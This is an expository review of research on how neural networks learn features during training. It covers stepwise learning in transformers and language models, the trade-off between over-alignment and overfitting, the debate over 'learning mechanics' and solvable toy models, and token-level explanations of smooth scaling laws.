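Current language models are built on the transformer architecture, whose characteristic component is the attention head. An attention head uses two trained matrices, W_K and W_Q, to determine how strongly each element of a sequence influences the others. These matrices enter the calculation only through the product W_KW_Qᵀ. This resembles a two-layer linear network, whose output depends on the weight matrices U and V only through UVᵀ.

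*Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues, 2023) uses this resemblance to prove a version of saddle-to-saddle dynamics. The proof assumes that the matrices in the attention heads are diagonal, that only these matrices are trained, and that their entries start at a very small size α. Training then proceeds in stages, each lasting time of order log(1/α). In each stage, at most one more diagonal entry grows to a noticeable size, so the rank of one such product rises by at most one.

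With diagonal matrices, each entry belongs to a fixed coordinate, so no direction has to turn. The theorem therefore covers how feature strengths grow in a nonlinear architecture, but not the alignment that precedes this growth. It also relies on several assumptions about how training proceeds, which Boix-Adserà and colleagues checked in experiments. In a toy task with one attention head, steps in the loss were already visible at α = 0.01.

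They then trained vision transformers, which process images, with full matrices and without the theorem's assumptions. For W_KW_Qᵀ, the difference between the trained and initial matrices had low rank, and this rank grew gradually during training. The effect was clearer on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, than on CIFAR-10. These experiments confirm the general pattern but do not test the predicted times. They also do not show whether the new directions are the ones that matter for the task, because rank measures only the number of directions.

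The simplified transformer that Kunin and colleagues study allows a more exact comparison. It has only linear attention and learns to solve regression problems from examples in its input. Each input sequence contains pairs (x_n, y_n) with y_n = β·x_n, where β changes between sequences, and the network must predict the last y. The attention heads can point in any direction, and the theory predicts that they learn the principal components of the inputs one by one.

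Each head multiplies three trained quantities, so κ = 3 and the waiting time depends on a power of the initial size. The lower bound on the waiting time is proportional to 1/λ², where λ is the component's variance, so halving the variance quadruples this bound if the starting size is the same. Simulations agreed closely with the predicted sequence. But this transformer lacks the nonlinear softmax that ordinary attention uses, and many of its weights start at exactly zero and stay there throughout training.

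### Language models

Language models represent words as vectors, which can be learned by factorising a matrix of word statistics. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) cites Levy and Goldberg's 2014 work, which connected *word2vec*, an early method for learning word vectors from large text collections, to factorising a matrix that records how often words occur together.

The same work applies the solution of Saxe and colleagues to a simplified model that predicts the next word. According to the solution, the model learns strong patterns in the word statistics before weak ones when trained with an ordinary squared loss, but learns them all at the same time when the squared loss is suitably weighted. The order of learning therefore depends on the loss as well as the text. Language models usually train with cross-entropy, for which this solution does not hold.

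In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied full language models at many points during pretraining, the first phase of training on text. They separated each model's last hidden state, the vector computed just before the output, from its readout, the matrix that turns this vector into scores for possible next words. They used three Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and one OLMo-2 model with seven billion.

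In one test, He and colleagues checked whether the one-billion-weight Pythia model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" or "is". After 1,000 training steps, the model's own readout gave "is" the higher score, but the readout from the end of training, applied to the same hidden state, gave "are" the higher score. They also trained probes, simple linear classifiers that predict from the hidden state whether the subject is singular or plural. Early in training, the probes could do this even though neither the model's own readout nor that of any other intermediate checkpoint yet expressed the information.

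The readout of the Pythia models reorganised between 0.4 and 1.1 percent of the way through training. He and colleagues tested whether the speed of this change matters by training small models of 31 million weights that differed only in the readout's learning rate. A higher rate made the readout develop earlier and closed the gap between probe and output sooner, with little effect on the final loss. They trained each model only once.

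As in silent alignment, internal structure appears before the behaviour that depends on it, but this seems to have a different cause. Silent alignment depends on small initial weights, whereas in these language models the readout has not yet learned to use the information in the hidden state. Probe accuracy also shows that some direction in the hidden states separates singular from plural, while alignment compares weights with input directions known in advance, and no such directions are known for ordinary text.

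### When stronger feature learning lowers accuracy

Even perfect alignment with the training data does not guarantee the best predictions. In *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026) multiplied the output of deep image classifiers by a constant c and divided the learning rate by c to vary how strongly the networks learn features. As in the earlier experiment with an output multiplier, a large c leads to lazy training and a small c to stronger feature learning.

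They trained a VGG network and three ResNets, two common families of deep image classifiers, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They ran each setting from three random starts, and all networks reached at least 99 percent accuracy on the training images. In every network, accuracy on new images was highest at an intermediate strength. For one network on CIFAR-100, the best accuracy was 53.57 percent at the default c = 1 and 59.76 percent at c = 1/16. Accuracy fell again at even smaller values of c. The networks had already passed their peak accuracy, so stopping too early did not cause this decline.

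Choosing c well mattered more on harder tasks. Yeom and colleagues generated artificial dog pictures from 32, 64 or 128 independent random numbers to control how varied the pictures were. The more varied the pictures, the more accuracy a ResNet lost when c was far from its best value.

To explain the optimum, they analyse a two-layer ReLU network that separates two classes. Each example is a fixed class direction plus Gaussian noise, and the size α of the initial weights takes the place of c. Early in training, while the loss barely changes, the neurons for each class turn towards the average of that class's training examples. Smaller initial weights make this phase last longer and bring the neurons closer to the average. Later training hardly changes these directions.

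But the average of a finite sample differs from the true class direction. Suppose the true direction has length one and the noise has standard deviation 0.5 in each of 100 coordinates. The average of 100 examples is about 27 degrees away from the true direction. A classifier that points along this average misclassifies 3.7 percent of new examples, while the best possible classifier misclassifies 2.3 percent. With 10,000 examples, the angle shrinks to 3 degrees and the two error rates are almost equal.

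Yeom and colleagues call this extra error over-alignment. Larger initial weights tie the classifier's direction less tightly to the sample average, so it can end up closer to the true direction, but it can also end up further away, which adds ordinary overfitting error. The best α balances the two errors, and it approaches zero when there is so much data that the sample average and the true direction coincide. The theorems about logarithmic alignment time use the population loss, which corresponds to this limit, so the trade-off cannot arise in them.

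The explanation rests on a proof that requires training examples of the same class to be at acute angles to one another and examples of different classes to be at obtuse angles. The noisy example above would violate this condition, which Yeom and colleagues themselves call strict. In the deep networks, they measured accuracy but not whether the weights aligned too closely with the training data, so over-alignment is only one possible cause of the decline at small c.

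Another experiment supports it indirectly. The theory suggests that the best multiplier c should be proportional to 1/(n²m), where n is the number of training examples and m is the width. Yeom and colleagues varied the width and the amount of data in five-layer convolutional image classifiers, and the best values followed this rule closely. Under this rule, doubling the training set divides the best multiplier by four, which means stronger feature learning. This is expected if a larger sample gives a more reliable direction to align with.

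## What a solvable model can explain: the arguments on each side

Researchers can accept every theorem about shallow networks and still disagree about what those theorems explain, because a proof covers only the network it describes. Applying it to a deep network trained on photographs or text needs a further argument that both networks behave alike, and for the same reason.

### The case for starting with solvable models

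Simon and colleagues made the fullest case for that step in April 2026. They argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging, which they call learning mechanics because they expect it to resemble the mechanics of physics. The theory would describe averages and other coarse statistics of training instead of following every weight, and researchers would judge it by comparing its numerical predictions with measurements.

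In this programme, solvable networks play the role that the harmonic oscillator, an idealised mass on a spring, plays in physics. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic forum essay, points out that physics students meet the oscillator in pendulums, then in electromagnetism and quantum field theory. Simon and colleagues value solved cases because these show which phenomena and mechanisms to look for in realistic networks. They add that a complete theory would have to include the solved cases, which limits what it can be.

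The harmonic oscillator is so useful because almost any smooth force is nearly proportional to displacement close to a stable equilibrium, and physicists can estimate the error of this approximation. Solvable networks have only part of this guarantee, which weakens the analogy. A tanh network with very small weights is almost linear, so the linear solution should describe its early training, but this argument no longer applies once the weights have grown. It never applies to ReLU networks, because ReLU has a kink at zero however small the weights are.

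Simon and colleagues concede that each nonlinear toy model describes only part of the dynamics and that no framework unites them. They also expect their theory to fail in some settings, and want researchers to teach those limits along with the theory.

In *Position*, Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) recommend more specifically that new studies prioritize the layered structure of networks over nonlinear activations until researchers have fully explored what linear layers can explain. Their reason is that in a linear network with a hidden layer, larger weights in one layer make those in the other change faster. This feedback produces the network's S-shaped learning curves, and a linear model without a hidden layer lacks it.

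Their best example is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it does well on new ones. Nam and colleagues attribute this delay to the size of the initial weights relative to the target, whereas researchers first suspected the artificial, algorithmic tasks on which they had found it. If the weights are relatively large, each needs to change only slightly to fit the training data, so training starts out lazy and the network learns useful features much later. Shrinking the initial weights or the network's output should therefore remedy the delay. Nam and colleagues reproduce results by Kumar and colleagues in which a smaller output multiplier removed it, both in a two-layer network trained on handwritten digits and in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. Changing a quantity from a linear model thus had the expected effect in nonlinear networks, which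 is better evidence than a similarity between two curves.

Nam and colleagues accept that some phenomena may depend on nonlinear activations. They argue only that nobody yet knows which ones.

### Has the theory been useful?

In *Quick Paper Review*, a critique of Simon and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, the reviewer thinks there will probably be some theory of deep learning but doubts that it will be broad or useful. The reviewer argues that theorists have mostly explained regularities that experimenters already knew, and have made few new predictions. The main exception is a set of rules for adjusting settings such as the learning rate as networks get wider, which lets engineers tune a small network and reuse the settings in a large one. The reviewer adds that experiments or simple toy models would have led to the same rules. This point partly supports the other side, since Nam and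 colleagues recommend simple toy models.

Simon and colleagues anticipated several general objections:

- To the complaint that decades of work have produced no theory, they reply that the practical success of deep learning is recent and that major sciences took decades to develop.
- To the complaint that solvable models are far too primitive to explain language models, they reply that "local theories" of single components can help before anyone understands the whole, as the rules for learning rates already do.
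- Some critics say that only a model's high-level behaviour matters. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its behaviour to psychology, and expect to need all three.
- Others expect AI systems to work out the theory first. Simon and colleagues answer that human experts will probably remain involved, and that people who oversee AI need a theory they can read.

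The reviewer finds the reply about AI the weakest, and also thinks the comparison with physics is a large concession. Learning mechanics is not meant to identify the algorithm a particular network has learned, so it could not be used to audit that network. The reply about local theories is sound, but its main example comes from the study of very wide networks and does not show that theorems about alignment time will be equally useful.

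### Features chosen in advance, in Gaussian data

In a teacher–student model, the researcher decides that features exist, that there are few of them, and that each is a direction in input space. A proof that gradient descent finds these features may therefore seem circular.

*The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) answers part of this objection. Classical statistical methods for such targets often rely on knowing that the output depends on a few directions. A neural network isn't given this information, so if it needs less data than a method with fixed features, the advantage comes from training. This is a good reply to the charge of circularity, because the student in the logarithmic-time theorems starts with an alignment of about m/d and has to learn the features itself.

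The reply does not settle whether natural data contain a few such directions. Gaussian inputs with equal variances have the same distribution in every direction, so only the outputs carry information about the features. Photographs and text have a great deal of structure in the inputs themselves. In phase retrieval, unequal variances alone replaced fast convergence with a much slower kind.

*Thoughts on learning mechanics* describes models with one hidden direction as the closest thing to a theory of data that its author knows, but says that no existing theory of data is satisfying. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* goes further, arguing that the missing explanation probably lies in the data because sophisticated theories of learning have had so much trouble connecting with the most advanced language models. The reviewer objects that the learner matters too, since a rock does not generalise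 from any amount of data. Simon and colleagues want both a theory of data and a theory of how networks learn from it.

### Nothing is composed across layers

Image classifiers seem to build complicated features out of simpler ones. Earlier layers respond to edges and textures, and later layers to parts of objects and whole objects. A network with one hidden layer cannot build features this way. Stacking linear layers does not help, because the resulting network can still compute only linear functions.

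Nam and colleagues ask whether the true role of depth is "purely dynamical or something more fundamental". Linear networks cannot settle this, because their depth changes only how training proceeds. *The Multiscale Single-Index Model* (2026) proposes a solvable alternative in which each layer corresponds to a different physical scale, and each stage of learning is a problem with one hidden direction. This model answers the objection that solvable models must be shallow, though the hierarchy is again built into the target. Simon and colleagues put solvable models of "genuinely deep, nonlinear learning" first on their list of open problems.

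### A direction in the input is not yet a concept

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, use "feature" to mean a direction in a hidden layer's activations that represents a recognisable property of the input. A layer can represent more of these features than it has neurons if their directions are not perpendicular, which is called superposition. The theorems instead concern a few perpendicular directions in the input, which need not mean anything to a person.

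Göring, London and colleagues (2025) raise a related problem in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, which compares three families of definitions of feature learning, based on the neural tangent kernel, hidden-layer activations and superposition. They argue that all three measure how strongly a network's features change, not how useful the changes are. They measure usefulness by subtracting the trained network's test error from the test error of kernel regression with the network's tangent kernel.

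To separate the strength of feature learning from its usefulness, Göring and colleagues trained networks on correct labels and on randomly shuffled ones. Shuffling destroys the relation between inputs and labels, so a measure of useful features should differ between the two cases. The change in the tangent kernel did not distinguish them for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. It did distinguish them for a fully connected network trained on an artificial task with about 3,000 or more examples, but the difference vanished when the network's output was rescaled, even though the rescaling barely affected test error.

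This criticism largely does not apply to alignment with a known teacher, which rises only if the weights turn towards directions that determine the correct output. But in image classifiers and transformers, researchers use substitute measures, such as change in the kernel, which can rise even if the weights do not turn towards such directions. A rise in these measures is therefore weak evidence that a deep network has aligned with anything useful.

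### A test case: sudden abilities and smooth loss curves

The dispute becomes more concrete when researchers use a toy model to explain a particular fact about large networks. The average loss of language models falls smoothly, roughly as a power of model size, data or training time, in patterns called scaling laws. Yet some abilities appear quite suddenly. One explanation for both facts is that a model learns many separate skills, each abruptly, and the average over all of them is smooth.

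The feedback between layers can explain the abrupt drop in loss. An attention head is useful only if several of its matrices are roughly right at once. While all of them are wrong, improving one hardly lowers the loss, so each receives a weak gradient. As one improves, the gradients for the others grow, and the loss drops quickly after a long plateau. Tasks that depend on a single component don't have this plateau.

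In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) derive formulas for how loss falls as a network learns. They assume that knowledge comes in discrete units, that networks learn the most useful units first, and that the k-th unit helps with a fraction of examples proportional to k^−(1+δ), with δ > 0. If each unit lowers the loss by the same amount on the examples that need it, the loss still to be removed after n units is proportional to n^−δ. If the time to learn a unit is also inversely proportional to how often examples need it, this remaining loss falls with training time t as t^(−δ/(1+δ)).

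They built an artificial task with this structure, made up of 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to classify the sum of three particular bits, out of 100, as odd or even. The loss on each subtask dropped abruptly, while the average loss across subtasks followed a power law. This shows that the explanation can work when the data have the right structure.

Michaud and colleagues assume that learning is discrete. Ben Arous and colleagues instead derive sharp learning steps from gradient flow in the quadratic network, and then derive a scaling law from those steps. But their theorem still assumes that the features are perpendicular and that their strengths follow a power law. It does not show that the skills needed to predict text are independent, or that their usefulness follows a power law.

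### One loss curve, several explanations

A smooth power law is poor evidence for hidden steps, because a model without steps can produce the same curve. One example is a linear model with no hidden layer, in which input j has variance 1/j and a target coefficient of 1/√j. Component j's contribution to the loss starts out proportional to 1/j² and immediately begins to decay like exp(−2t/j). The contributions add up to a loss close to 1/(2t). The loss of the quadratic student with feature strengths 1/j also falls like 1/t.

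The following table compares the two with the model of Michaud and colleagues, for components that contribute 1/j² to the loss (δ = 1).

| Model | Loss on one component | Time to learn component j | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no hidden layer | Falls from the first step | proportional to j | 1/t |
| Quadratic student | Plateau, then an S-shaped drop | proportional to j log d | 1/t, with t in units of log d |
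| Michaud and colleagues | Single jump | proportional to j² | 1/√t |

The two models with sudden transitions give different exponents for how loss falls with training steps. A feature that contributes a hundredth as much to the loss takes ten times as long to learn in the quadratic student, and a hundred times as long in the model of Michaud and colleagues. For general δ, the quadratic student's exponent is 2δ/(1+δ), twice that of the other model. "Many small transitions" therefore covers several hypotheses, and measured exponents can help to tell them apart. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model of Michaud and colleagues usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. The rival Domino model gives equal exponents for training steps and model size, which seems closer to published results, though it does not fit everything either.

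A harder test of a theory is whether it can predict an exponent from measurements of the data before training. According to Simon and colleagues, no framework can do this reliably in realistic settings.

### Looking at single words

The explanations differ more clearly in what they imply for individual examples. Michaud and colleagues examined the Pythia language models on about ten million tokens, the words and word fragments that such models predict. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that tokens in the larger group depend on several skills at once, but acknowledge that it may be simpler to assume a smooth underlying process. Their suggestion is hard to test without an independent way to count the skills behind a token, because a sum of enough small steps can approximate any falling curve.

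Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such skills by grouping examples whose loss changes in similar ways during training. In arithmetic and English text, they found groups with interpretable breakthroughs that were not visible in the average loss. This is evidence that hidden transitions exist, but not that everything a model learns consists of them.

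In the largest test, *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) carried out more than 110 training runs, with models of up to six billion weights and up to 300 billion tokens of text. They considered three possible origins of the power law: the training procedure as a whole, a power law in each token's own loss, or differences in when the model learns each token. The results favour the third, because the same token showed similar loss curves in runs with different random seeds, and many tokens' curves showed a plateau, a drop and another plateau.

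Wang and colleagues then fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and took the time at the curve's centre as the token's learning time. Using these times and one average shape for the drop, they closely reproduced how fast the overall loss fell. The same method worked when they varied the amount of data or the model size instead of the training time.

The agreement is partly a consistency check, because the curves were fitted to the same losses whose average they reproduce. Wang and colleagues also measured the distribution of learning times instead of deriving it. Still, their results are direct evidence that much of the learning on single tokens happens within short periods of training. The linear model without a hidden layer does not predict this.

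In the solved network, a feature learned ten times as late also takes ten times as long to grow. Results from Wang and colleagues fit this pattern badly. They sorted tokens into 40 groups by learning time and found that the drops had very similar shapes, which they model by shifting a single curve without stretching it. If late drops are as short as early ones, tokens do not behave like independent features of different strengths. The results would fit better with skills that depend on other skills and develop quickly once those are learned.

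Two papers give further reason to suspect that skills depend on one another. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the additive picture for treating skills as independent. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. An experiment could test for dependence by adding training examples of a component skill only. The model should then learn the combined skill earlier if the skills depend on one another, but no sooner if they are independent.

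Changing the size of the initial weights would test the mechanism more specifically. In the two-layer linear network, dividing ρ by 100 delays the learning of a feature of strength λ by about 2.3/λ, which separates the drops in the loss. However, Kunin (2025) shows that the loss of a two-layer ReLU network on CIFAR-10 images can look smooth even when the initial weights are very small. Kunin suggests that many small steps run together, but the loss curve alone is not enough to distinguish this from learning without steps.

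### Possibility, mechanism, prediction and guidance

A proof about a toy model can show that something is possible. The logarithmic-time theorems prove that gradient descent on a non-convex loss need not get stuck or search a million-dimensional space for a very long time, even when it starts from random weights. One example is enough to establish that this is possible, so it does not matter that the model is unrealistic.

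A proof can also identify a mechanism. The theorems show that, in the solved networks, gradient descent amplifies a small overlap present by chance at initialization. For any other network, this mechanism is a hypothesis. If it holds, waiting times should depend on the logarithm of the initial overlap, and strong features should be learned first. Experiments on shallow nonlinear networks support parts of this hypothesis. In deep networks, researchers have mostly confirmed the order of learning or early changes inside the network, which other mechanisms could also produce.

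Numerical predictions are accurate for networks that satisfy the assumptions, and sometimes for similar networks. They do not yet extend to language models, because the formulas take the feature strengths λ_j as inputs, and researchers have no established way to determine these from a collection of text before training.

The theorems have been least useful for guiding interventions. For the networks they cover, they do imply that extra neurons barely shorten the search for a feature and that batches much larger than d examples save few further steps. But Yeom and colleagues point out that theories of feature learning often imply only that more of it is better, whereas an intermediate amount tends to work best in practice.

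The successful interventions described here have other origins. The rules for learning rates come from the theory of very wide networks, and the remedy for grokking comes from the distinction between lazy and rich training. Wang and colleagues chose training data using learning times measured in a training run they had already completed, not derived from a theorem. They continued training from step 2,000, giving more weight to texts with many tokens that a reference model had learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and less to texts with few. The loss on held-out text fell 11 percent faster than with the original mixture.
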